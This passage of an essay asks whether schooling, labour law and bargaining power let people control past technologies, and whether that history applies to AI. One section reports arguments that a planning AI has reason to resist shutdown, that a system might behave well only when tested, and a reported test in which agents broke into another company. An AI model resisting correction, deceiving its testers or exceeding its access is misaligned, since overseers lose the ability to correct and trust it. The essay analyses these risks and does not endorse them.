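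The Factory Acts are a clearer success for law, since an eight-year-old could not have negotiated a shorter day with any amount of schooling. Acts of 1802 and 1819 had already limited children's hours, but mill owners could largely ignore them because there was no proper inspection. The 1833 act created only four inspectors for the whole country, but they reported to the government and pressed for stronger laws.

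The dates weaken the case for compulsory schooling more than the case for schooling in general. In the 1840s about two-thirds of bridegrooms and half of brides in England and Wales could sign the marriage register, and many of the new clerical jobs must have gone to people who had learned to read without being compelled to. Law and schooling also overlapped, since the 1833 act dealt with both and compulsory attendance kept children from competing with adults for work.

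### Who chooses the machine

Owners may also decide how much skill a job needs. The American writer Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, made this argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He thought managers used new machines and close supervision to separate planning from doing. In his account, they collected the craftsman's knowledge in the office, divided his job into simple parts and hired lower-paid workers to do each one. This process is called deskilling. If it is the general trend, schools may be preparing pupils for skilled jobs that owners are eliminating.

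Braverman distrusted figures that showed skill requirements rising. American statisticians counted truck drivers as semi-skilled and drivers of horse teams as unskilled labourers, so the switch from horses to trucks looked like an increase in skill. Critics replied that he mistook managers' plans for what actually happened and said too little about workers who resisted them. His theory also has trouble explaining the growing demand for graduates described in the race model, though he could answer that a few people now planned the work of many others.

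David Noble studied one such choice in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate the machine tools that cut metal parts. In the record-playback method, a machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. Numerical control moved the skilled work to the office, where a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on punched tape. The US Air Force paid MIT to develop numerical control and bought the machines for its contractors, and record-playback faded away.

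Noble argued that numerical control won partly because managers wanted to take decisions about the work away from unionised machinists. They only partly succeeded, because tapes contained mistakes and cutting tools wore out, so factories still needed skilled people beside the machines to keep operating control. There was also an engineering reason to choose numerical control. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves too complex for a machinist to cut by hand, and record-playback could only copy what a machinist had done. That is a good reason to prefer numerical control for aircraft, but it does not explain why other factories, which mostly made simpler parts, adopted it too.

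A later comparison suggests that owners did have a choice and that training affected it. In *Computerised Machine Tools, Manpower Consequences and Skill Utilisation* (1983), Gert Hartmann and three colleagues compared British and West German factories. German firms more often let machinists program the tools, while British firms tended to give the job to a separate office. German machinists had usually served a thorough apprenticeship, so their employers risked less by leaving programming to them.

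### The minimum wage in the race

American economists have better data than historians of the power loom, and can put law and schooling into the same equation. Vogel (2025), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, added one term to the race model. In the notation used earlier, with M for the minimum wage after inflation and t for the year, his equation is roughly

ln(skill premium) = a + ct − b ln(S/U) − m ln(M)

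Here a and c are constants, b measures how far a larger supply of graduates lowers the premium, and m measures how far a higher minimum wage lowers it. In the working paper, Vogel (2023) estimated b at 0.51 to 0.60 and m at 0.14 to 0.20. Inflation cut the real minimum wage by 27 per cent between 1979 and 1989. He estimated that this raised the college premium by 3.7 to 5.3 per cent, about a third of the actual rise, and that slower growth in the supply of graduates raised it by 6.2 to 7.2 per cent, about half. Schooling therefore affected the gap more than the minimum wage did in that decade, but this one labour law had more than half as large an effect.

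At first a higher minimum wage raises pay only for the lowest-paid workers. In Vogel's model those workers later move to better jobs and use their current pay as a starting point when they bargain with new employers, so the increase gradually spreads to higher-paid jobs. In data from the American states, the effect on the premium roughly tripled over a few years. This could explain why earlier studies, which looked at short periods, found little effect beyond the worst-paid jobs.

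The minimum wage may also explain the slowdown in demand for graduates in the early 1990s that puzzled Autor and colleagues. Vogel finds that much or all of the slowdown disappears once he includes the minimum wage, which recovered after the 1980s. The national estimates rest on only 55 years of data and depend somewhat on how one draws the trend in demand. An earlier study by Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney had found that including the minimum wage made little difference to the results. The comparisons between states are stronger evidence, because minimum wages changed differently from state to state. In the published abstract, Vogel says only that minimum wages "play a role" in the college premium.

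Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* reports a similar finding from within the race model. Strong unions and a solid minimum wage helped lower the college premium in the late 1970s by raising pay in jobs that did not require a degree.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested their theory on American wages in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They compared groups of workers by age, sex, education and other traits, and measured how much of each group's work had been in routine tasks that industries then automated. They concluded that automation accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. By their estimate, it cut the real wages of men who had not finished high school by 8.8 per cent. These men had the least education, which shows that education protected those who had it.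 But more education might not have protected everyone, since the number of good jobs left after automation need not grow with the number of people qualified to do them.

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and America were flat from 1770 to 1840 and again after 1970. In the first period many workers had little or no schooling, while in the second almost all had gone to secondary school. On these figures, mass schooling was not enough to give most people control over the gains. Unions were weak in the first period and lost strength in the second, though technology and trade also changed.

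### Schools built for obedience

So far schooling and political power have appeared as rival explanations, and both have been assumed to be good for workers. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan questions the second assumption in *Raised to Obey* (2024). She argues that states in Europe and the Americas built mass primary schooling mainly to make people obey. Rulers expanded schools when internal conflict made them fear the population, and they wanted teachers to instil discipline and respect for authority before children were old enough to rebel. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded primary schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. In many countries the state took charge of primary schools well before it allowed competitive elections.

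This would be a serious problem for the view that mass schooling gave ordinary people political control. England fits her sequence poorly, because many working men got the vote before the state built a national school system, but it fits her account of rulers' motives better. In 1867 Robert Lowe, a politician who had opposed extending the vote, told the Commons that it would now be necessary to get "our future masters to learn their letters".

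But schools may have effects their founders did not intend. A child taught to read the Bible and the factory rules can also read a union pamphlet, so schooling may have helped create the voters, unions and reformers whom Acemoglu and Johnson credit. The Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for a vote for every man, had a widely read newspaper, the Northern Star. William Lovett, the cabinet-maker who helped write their charter, wanted working people to run their own schools. If education made such campaigns possible, treating it as a rival cause to politics understates its effect.

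One test of this reply is whether people with little schooling could organise. In 1889 London's dockers, among the least skilled workers in the country, went on strike and won sixpence an hour. A docker aged thirty that year had turned ten in 1869, before the state began to build schools on a large scale. Some of the strike's leaders were keen readers, and Chartists had read the Northern Star aloud to people who couldn't read it. So a movement needed some people who could read, but it could win without every member being fully schooled.

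Places with schools but few rights are a harder test of education's effect. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, though enforcement was patchy for decades. In 1844 handloom weavers in the Prussian province of Silesia, facing falling pay and competition from machines, attacked the houses and mills of the merchants who employed them. Soldiers killed eleven people. Despite Prussia's schools, these weavers had won no better terms than the unschooled or partly schooled weavers of Lancashire, although Silesia was also poorer to begin with.

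Researchers can also check whether children whom the law kept in school longer later took more part in politics. Kevin Milligan, Enrico Moretti and Philip Oreopoulos did this in *Does Education Improve Citizenship?* (2004). They found that extra schooling made Americans more likely to vote, but found no clear effect on voting in Britain. But most of the pupils affected by the British laws were teenagers who could already read, so the result is weak evidence of what learning to read did for a mill worker in 1840.

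## Whether past technologies are a guide to AI

The experience of handloom weavers and high school graduates is evidence about AI only if AI resembles the machines they lived with. People who say that education can keep AI under control seldom state this assumption. Stated in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People kept control of the powerful technologies of the past.
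2. They did so mainly by raising schooling and skills.
3. AI is like those technologies in the ways that let schooling and skills work.
4. People can raise schooling and skills again, by enough and in time.
5. So people can keep control of AI mainly by raising schooling and skills.

"Control" also has to mean the same thing throughout.

Acemoglu and Johnson dispute premise 2 because they give most of the credit to new tasks and bargaining power. Other critics deny that AI resembles earlier machines, that more schooling can help against it, or even that people controlled earlier machines.

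### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI resembles earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they argue that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

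They argue that powerful technologies change society slowly. After someone invents an AI method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. A better method does not remove these later delays. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. AI has had similar delays. The program AlphaZero mastered board games in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let cars learn by trial and error on public roads. If AI in general takes decades, schools have time to adjust, since thirty years is enough to take two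 successive intakes of children from age five to eighteen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop a capable system from gaining dangerous power. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-outs. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of instructing and supervising AI systems, much as factory workers moved from handling materials to watching automated lines.

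Education has a modest place in this account. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI literacy and workforce training to become more valuable as automation spreads, and they want governments to invest in both because companies will spend too little. But they expect market forces to do most to keep people in control, with regulation filling the gaps. Many of their historical examples are about law. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies, for instance, cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. So one can agree that AI resembles earlier technologies and still reject the premise that education was the main way people controlled them.

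Their evidence that markets reward safe AI is thin. They compare four self-driving car companies and find that the more careful ones did better. Waymo leads, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was about to close. But social media feeds also run on AI, and they concede that neither competition nor regulators did much to limit the harm from those feeds, partly because it is hard to trace a teenager's troubles to a feed. An AI tutor or adviser may be more like a feed than a car. Their analysis also excludes military AI, which includes the AI systems most comparable to the atomic bomb.

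### How the case has changed since 2025

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separated their economic argument from their safety argument. A reader can accept that AI will spread slowly without accepting that it will be easy to control.

They also changed their minds about why AI seems to spread so fast. At first they dismissed the feeling as a bias, but they now think it has a real cause, although they still think this cause speeds up diffusion only slightly. In the 1990s many people got used to the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to become affordable. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Yet nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any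 given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made the choice of model automatic, a design change that increased use more than nearly a year of learning by users had.

Their biggest revision concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if this happened, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview the same year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan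 on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the main effects to take decades.

Past technologies are a guide to AI only if AI resembles them, and insiders disagree about whether it still does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, thinks the world is evidently in the early stages of the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells AI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI systems to outdo people within a few years at the engineering behind AI experiments, but doubts that this will make the systems dramatically different in nature.

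The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Children grow gradually too, but parents can no longer physically control a sixteen-year-old as they could a small child.

The economic argument concerns who controls the gains and how much time a society has to use its political control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would be evidence against this argument, and say they have seen no examples. Their safety argument concerns operating control and authority over the system. It rests partly on their predictions that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not think small donations to charity are a good test of such persuasion,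 because people often give willingly.

They also say that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. That is already in some doubt, since OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Machines that pursue goals

A power loom could put a weaver out of work, but it could not resist being switched off. Norbert Wiener thought that machines able to outplay their designers at a game might also be harder to stop. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he questioned the assumption that people can step in when a machine goes wrong, because a fast machine may finish before they understand what it is doing. He argued that they should therefore be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Education helps less with such a machine than with a loom, because even a well-trained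 operator may understand the mistake too late.

Some earlier machines had goals in a limited sense. The governor on a steam engine kept the speed steady, and Wiener described such feedback devices as purposeful. But a governor cannot predict what the engine driver will do and plan around him.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an AI system that plans well enough has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody programmed it to value survival. This is because it can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

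Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this remedy into a small model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth zero, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the person always judges correctly, then

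E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the robot's expected value if it lets the person decide, and the right side is the highest expected value it can get by deciding alone. If the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and letting the person decide is worth 6. A robot that was certain of U would gain nothing by letting the person decide.

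The robot also has less reason to ask a person who is often wrong. If the person misjudges a proportion p of cases, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10p in this example, and once p passes 0.4 the robot does better by acting alone. Training the people who oversee such a machine would therefore give it more reason to accept correction. Education has a role here, but it is in teaching a specialist skill, and it depends on engineers having built the machine this way.

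Wiener and Russell are talking about authority over the system. One reply is that people have long controlled horses, employees and companies, which all have goals of their own. But companies are made up of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or go to the police.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that takes its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This reply works for a clumsy system, but a system that behaves well only when it is being tested would pass the tests. They call such deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI. The argument from goals would be much weaker if increasingly capable systems working on long projects kept accepting shutdown when it meant failing at their task and they had no sign of being tested.

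### If employers and states stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. Employers needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, institutions can drift away from what most people want even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Losses in one area then spread to others. A company with few employees can still lobby, and a government that depends on that company's taxes has good reason to listen.

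The argument concerns political control and control over the gains from technology. It fits the case of the London dockers, who won their 1889 strike with little schooling because the port could not run without them. It also casts doubt on the premise that people can raise schooling again. If governments paid for schools partly to get useful workers and soldiers, a government that needed neither would have less reason to pay.

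Oil states are a rough test, because their governments can live on revenue from a resource that takes few people to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway already had free elections and strong unions when companies struck oil there in 1969, and it kept both. So a government can depend less on its people's taxes without taking away their votes, at least where democracy came first. But Norway still needed people to work as nurses and teachers, and a government with capable enough AI might not.

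Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise of the argument from lost leverage, since they expect people to keep working as supervisors of AI. Supervisors who can stop the machines have leverage. A hundred who can shut a port might be harder to ignore than ten thousand unemployed dockers, though those hundred might bargain only for themselves. The argument would look much weaker if AI took over most paid work in some country and, a generation later, ordinary people there still had good incomes and a real say in government.

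### When the machine can learn the lesson too

People who lost their work to earlier machines, or at least their children, could learn to do something the machines could not. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle, and asks what use brain power will have when machines replace it too. No training could have kept horses in work after the tractor arrived, and the economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human workers might be replaced in the same way.

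The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, describes how AI could learn any skill. A company pays enough people to be recorded doing a task, then adds the recordings to the next round of training. He says he has yet to hear why any human ability should be beyond AI, and thinks the burden of proof has moved to the doubters.

If he is right, good schools will not be enough. A government could train twice as many accountants, but the textbooks and worked examples that teach them can also train software. If the software prepares a set of accounts for £2, few clients will pay a person much more for the same work. This mainly threatens control over the gains from AI.

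Narayanan and Kapoor note some obstacles. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and firms and their customers may not want to share private data. They also argue that the price of a task falls once machines can do it, so people move to other tasks, including ones that don't exist yet. On this view, there will still be work even if machines one day do everything that people now do for a living. Narayanan advises people to build judgement, taste and skills that complement AI. The blogger could answer that a company can record people exercising judgement too. But the fact that nobody has proved AI can't learn something is weak evidence that it will learn it soon or cheaply.

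The best test is whether people or AI systems do the new work. If people who lose their jobs to AI move into newly created occupations and still hold them ten years later, the argument is wrong, at least for now. If AI systems do most of the new tasks from the start, retraining will not help many people for long.

### Whether anyone steered the earlier machines

Wiener, Russell, and Kulveit and his colleagues all worry that people will lose control they once had. An older group of critics doubts that societies ever had much political control over technology. If they are right, that would undermine the first premise of the inference from past technologies to AI.

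The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies adopt whatever method is most efficient, and that people do little more than note which method that is. He called these methods as a whole "technique" and counted modern schooling as part of it, because schools fit children to the society that technique has made. In his view, more schooling would produce better-adjusted people who had no more say in which methods were adopted.

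Ellul's claim is hard to refute. If a country bans a chemical, a follower of Ellul can say that a more efficient one had become available. A better counterexample is a society that turns down a working technology at real cost. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and the plant never opened. Narayanan and Kapoor note that public backlash held back nuclear power in many countries.

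Langdon Winner made a more modest case in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Researchers at the University of California had developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. The machine was expensive and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The researchers were highly trained and worked at a public university, but the growers and pickers who lost out had no real say. This is only one case, but it shows that a society can have many skilled specialists and still have little political control over technology.

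David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that such decisions often go wrong because people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits this only in part. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and public health experts warned of the danger within a couple of years, but they had little influence on the industry or the government. The harm to children's brains became clear only decades later, when engines and refineries relied on lead, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Cases in which a society changed course early because of a forecast, or late at little expense, would count against Collingridge's argument.

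Narayanan and Kapoor accept half of Collingridge's dilemma, in that they think AI's social effects are largely unpredictable. They point out that AI companions took most observers by surprise. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it instead of trying to foresee everything. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to reverse. Societies would have more time to act on what they learn if AI spread slowly, but less if a product is released to everyone at once.

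Schools face the same dilemma, because the people who write the curriculum have to decide now what to teach a child who starts school in 2026 and may still be working in the 2080s. Their task is easier if Schultz was right that schooling makes people better at dealing with change in general.

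## Whether schooling came before industrial success

If Schultz was right that schooling helps people deal with any kind of change, places with good schools should have had an advantage when the first factories arrived. Economic historians can test this because nineteenth-century governments counted pupils and workers county by county.

### Britain led with ordinary schools

Britain industrialised first, but David Mitch, a historian of English literacy, found that it did not lead Europe in schooling or literacy. In *The Rise of Popular Literacy in Victorian England* (1992), he estimated that only about 5 per cent of male workers in 1841 had jobs that strictly required reading and writing. He concluded that education contributed little to English economic growth during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote that England led "despite, not because of, her formal education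 system". In *Education and Catch-up in the Industrial Revolution*, Becker, Hornung and Woessmann (2011) quote both conclusions before presenting evidence from Prussia that suggests the opposite.

English schooling may even have declined. Alexandra de Pleijt used records of literacy, schools and enrolment to estimate the English population's total years of schooling from 1300 to 1900. Her abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did schooling drive the Industrial Revolution?* (2015), reports a strong fall in educational attainment between about 1750 and 1830. She thinks human capital helped the economy before the Industrial Revolution but played no part in the revolution itself.

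That goes too far if human capital includes everything people know how to do, because her figures count years of schooling but not years of apprenticeship. People also still had some schooling, and in the model of Nelson and Phelps, the amount of education matters, not whether it is growing. But her findings do count against the idea that the British kept up with their machines by *raising* schooling.

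Britain had plenty of good mechanics, as *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) shows with a series of examples. James Watt's backer, John Roebuck, asked him what most held up building steam engines, and Watt replied that it was always "smith-work". Thomas Newcomen's earlier engine did not pump properly until about 1712, when metalworkers near Birmingham helped him make the valves. Any competent carpenter could build the jenny, the first famous spinning machine, but Richard Arkwright's later machine had rollers and gears that required clockmakers. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken so many clockmakers and instrument makers from London that he could hardly find any for ordinary work.

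France had better theorists than Britain. Gaspard de Prony's textbook of 1790 had a chapter on steam engines that was better than anything in English, and French engineering schools taught from mathematically advanced books. Yet French steelmakers, with strong government support, could not reliably make the high-quality steel that the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman had developed in 1740. Huntsman's competitors in Sheffield soon copied it. Much of the skill had never been written down, such as how to keep a furnace at an even heat for days with the local coal.

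Mokyr therefore credits a skilled minority. He and Ralf Meisenzahl distinguished the few great inventors from the "tweakers" who improved new machines and the "implementers" who built and installed them. Most of these people learned their trade as apprentices, working beside a master from about the age of fourteen. English guilds were weak by then, so a growing trade could take on more apprentices quickly. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) makes the same case for wrights, who were highly skilled mechanical craftsmen, and *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022) makes it for the makers of navigation and surveying instruments.

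This minority had some schooling. Employers advertised for smiths and watchmakers in newspapers, so they must have expected many of these craftsmen to read the advertisements or know someone who did. John Whitehurst, a Derby clockmaker who advised Watt, had little formal education beyond his apprenticeship but wrote a book on geology. Reading helped such men, but that does not mean the mills also needed literate spinners.

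### Mechanics and readers in 41 counties

Kelly and colleagues tested the argument by comparing the 41 counties of England. They asked why the textile industry employed so many men in some counties by 1831 and so few in others. Gloucestershire had dominated the woollen trade in the mid-eighteenth century, but by 1851 it was a backwater and West Yorkshire had taken its place.

No census recorded occupations in the 1790s, so the researchers estimated each county's mechanical skill in that decade from the 1851 census, which listed people's ages, occupations and birthplaces. A mechanic in his sixties in 1851 would typically have started his apprenticeship in the late 1790s. The researchers therefore calculated the percentage of men in their sixties born in each county who worked as mechanics or toolmakers. Because they went by birthplace, a mechanic born in Shropshire who had moved to Manchester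 still counted for Shropshire.

Mechanical skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to large markets together explain about 70 per cent of the variation between counties in textile employment in 1831. A county with 10 per cent more mechanics than another had about 20 per cent more of its men in textiles, other things being equal. Low wages mattered because they were typical of areas with poor farmland, where people had already turned to manufacturing. Adding literacy, booksellers, banks, lawyers and population density to the analysis raised the share explained by only about one percentage point.

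The mills might have attracted the mechanics instead of the other way round. Economists address this problem with an instrument, something that affects the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. Kelly and colleagues used the fees that families paid for watchmaking apprenticeships between 1750 and 1780. Fees were low where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. These fees mostly date from before the big mills, so the mills can hardly have caused them. When the researchers used only the part of the variation in skill that the fees predicted, the estimated effect of skill was larger, though less precise. Low fees might simply have reflected low prices in poor counties, but the fees predicted skill about as well when the researchers divided them by local wages.

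The fees are a fairly weak instrument, since on their own they explain less than a quarter of the variation in mechanical skill. The measure of literacy is weaker still, because it is the percentage of convicts from each county who could read and write, and convicts were hardly typical. The estimate for literacy is also so imprecise that its margin of error includes an effect as large as that of mechanical skill. The study is therefore good evidence that mechanics mattered, but much weaker evidence that literacy did not. In the published version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), literacy still has little explanatory power.

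The result also applies only to textiles. Mechanical skill does not help explain where metalworking grew, once one allows for coal and the old metalworking districts of the West Midlands. Those districts had their own skills in smelting and forging, some more than two centuries old, which a count of mechanics would not include.

### French subscribers and French schools

Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer compared French cities in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015). They estimated where knowledgeable people lived from subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert's reference work, which described workshops and machines as well as philosophy. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after 1750, when French industry began to develop, but not before then. Cities with higher literacy were more prosperous to begin with, but they did not grow faster.

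The *Encyclopédie* cost far more than a mechanic could afford, so its subscribers were a different minority from the craftsmen of Lancashire. They could finance a mill, manage one or hear about a British machine early. In both countries, a small group with unusual knowledge predicts industrial growth better than general literacy does, though most of the English craftsmen lacked the French subscribers' book learning.

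Other work on France is more favourable to schools. *Primary education and economic growth in nineteenth-century France* finds that municipalities with high early enrolment in primary schools grew faster between the 1830s and 1914. It uses a municipality's proximity to a printing press set up before 1500 as an instrument for enrolment. But a town with a printing press in 1500 probably also had merchants and scholars, and their descendants may have helped the local economy in ways unrelated to primary schools.

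Squicciarini looked at what French schools taught. Strongly Catholic districts were no poorer than others until the Second Industrial Revolution, the later wave of industry that included chemicals and electricity. Their schools were slower to introduce a technical curriculum and gave more time to religion. Industry in these districts fell behind ten to fifteen years later, when the pupils reached working age, most of all in the sectors that needed the most skill. So schooling seems to have mattered more as industry grew more technical, but it had to include technical subjects, a difference that a count of pupils would not have shown.

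### Prussia, the best case for schools

Prussia had some of the best schools in the world and, because it industrialized after Britain, mainly had to copy British machines. If educated people adapt faster, the effect should be visible there. Becker and colleagues tested this idea on 334 Prussian counties, using official counts from 1816, 1849 and 1882.

In 1816, some twenty years before industrialisation took off, Prussian school enrolment varied widely, often for reasons that had little to do with industry. In western Pomerania, on the Baltic coast, between 72 and 77 per cent of children were in school in counties that had been Prussian since 1720, compared with between 17 and 34 per cent in neighbouring counties that had only just passed from Swedish to Prussian rule.

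Comparing later schooling with later factory work would be misleading, because factories could draw children out of school or make parents rich enough to keep them there. Becker and colleagues therefore used school enrolment in 1816, which later factories could not have affected, as an instrument for the schooling of adults in 1849 and for literacy in 1871. They also controlled for towns, looms, mining, farming, roads and shipping.

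The table shows the main estimates as percentages of the whole population, including children. The 1849 figures cover factory workers, and the 1882 figures cover everyone in manufacturing.

| Industry | Average share of population, 1849 | Effect of one more year of schooling | Average share of population, 1882 | Effect of 10 points more literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 0.6 | +0.11 | 3.1 | +0.9 |
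| Textiles | 0.3 | −0.05 | 3.9 | −0.3 |
| Other industries | 0.9 | +0.12 | 4.6 | +0.7 |
| All industries | 1.8 | +0.18 | 11.6 | +1.4 |

One more year of schooling increased factory employment in 1849 by about a tenth. If adults in every county had averaged 1.9 years of schooling, as in the least-schooled counties, instead of the actual average of 5.2, factory employment in 1849 would have been about a third lower. By a similar calculation, manufacturing employment in 1882 would have been more than two-fifths lower. Both projections are rough because they extend a straight line from small differences in schooling to very large ones.

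The textile figures are too close to zero to count as an effect in either direction. Becker and colleagues suggest that textile machines developed gradually from older ones, so workers had less to adapt to, and that textile mills employed more children. This explanation fits Prussia, where textiles never led industrialisation, better than it fits Lancashire. The Prussian and English results may not conflict, because the English comparison that found no role for literacy covered textiles, and Prussian schools made no difference there either.

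In another respect, the Prussian results are the reverse of the French ones. Elementary and middle schools mattered, but secondary schools and universities did not, possibly because so few people attended them. Secondary enrolment averaged under 5 per cent, and Prussia never had more than eight universities. The main comparisons also lack a measure like the English count of mechanics, so they cannot show whether schools mattered more than craft skill.

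The Cambridge economist Jeremy Edwards rejects the finding. In *A replication of "Education and catch-up in the industrial revolution"* (2018), he argues that enrolment in 1816 was correlated with other influences on industry that Becker and colleagues had left out. When he added them and chose among the possible variables by a systematic procedure, schooling had, if anything, a negative effect on industrialisation. In his appendix to *Did Protestantism Promote Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, Edwards stresses that Prussia had acquired its territories at very different times, and that historians of the German economy pay close attention to regional differences. For example, if a region had both good schools and a long tradition of trade, the effects of trade could be mistaken for effects of schooling when the region was compared with others.

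Becker and colleagues had tried to rule this out. They allowed for whether a county lay in the west, whether it is now in Poland and when it became Prussian. They also compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of any characteristic that stays the same. The effect of schooling remained after each check. But they admit that some unmeasured condition, such as a good site for a railway, may have accompanied good schools in 1816 and started to matter only when the factories came. They therefore say their method cannot establish cause and effect beyond doubt.

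They tried a second instrument, a county's distance from Wittenberg. Martin Luther taught there and wanted every Christian to read the Bible, so literacy was higher nearby. In a paper on Protestantism, Edwards (2016) rejects this instrument too, because he thinks distance from Wittenberg was related to prosperity for reasons other than literacy.

In an earlier version of his critique, *Education and Industrialization in Prussia* (2013), Edwards concluded only that education did not play an important role in Prussia's catching up. In the later version he found a negative effect, which suggests that the result is sensitive to the choice of variables. FORRT's *Education and Catch-up in the Industrial Revolution*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists his paper as the only reproduction of the study and records the outcome as mixed. Becker and colleagues do not appear to have published a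 reply. It would be rash to conclude that schools held Prussia back, but the best historical evidence that mass schooling helped a country to industrialise is in dispute.

### Japan's schools and its translators

In 1872, the year Japan's first railway opened, the new Meiji government passed a law calling for more than 50,000 primary schools. According to official figures, about 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls were enrolled in 1873. Some farmers burned schools down because they resented the fees and needed their children's labour. Enrolment passed 90 per cent in the first years of the twentieth century.

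The success of Japan's cotton mills is weak evidence that mass schooling led to industrial success, although the timing fits. The Osaka Spinning Company opened the country's first really successful large cotton mill in 1883, when a child who had started school at six in 1873 turned sixteen. But most workers in the cotton mills were girls and young women, and even in 1890 fewer than a third of girls were enrolled in school. Many of the boys who did go to school would have had some lessons without the new law, because Japan already had thousands of village schools.

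The mill depended much more obviously on one man. Its backers asked Takeo Yamanobe, a Japanese student in London, to learn the spinning business. He switched to studying engineering, worked for a time in a Lancashire mill and came home to run the new mill with British machinery. This is close to Mokyr's account of how skill spreads, though Yamanobe was somewhat older than a typical apprentice.

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein studied how translated books could pass on technical knowledge more cheaply than sending people to Lancashire. In 1870 most technical books were in a handful of western European languages, so someone who could read only Japanese had little to read about running a factory. The Japanese government paid for translations on a large scale, which first required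 people to invent Japanese words for foreign machines and processes.

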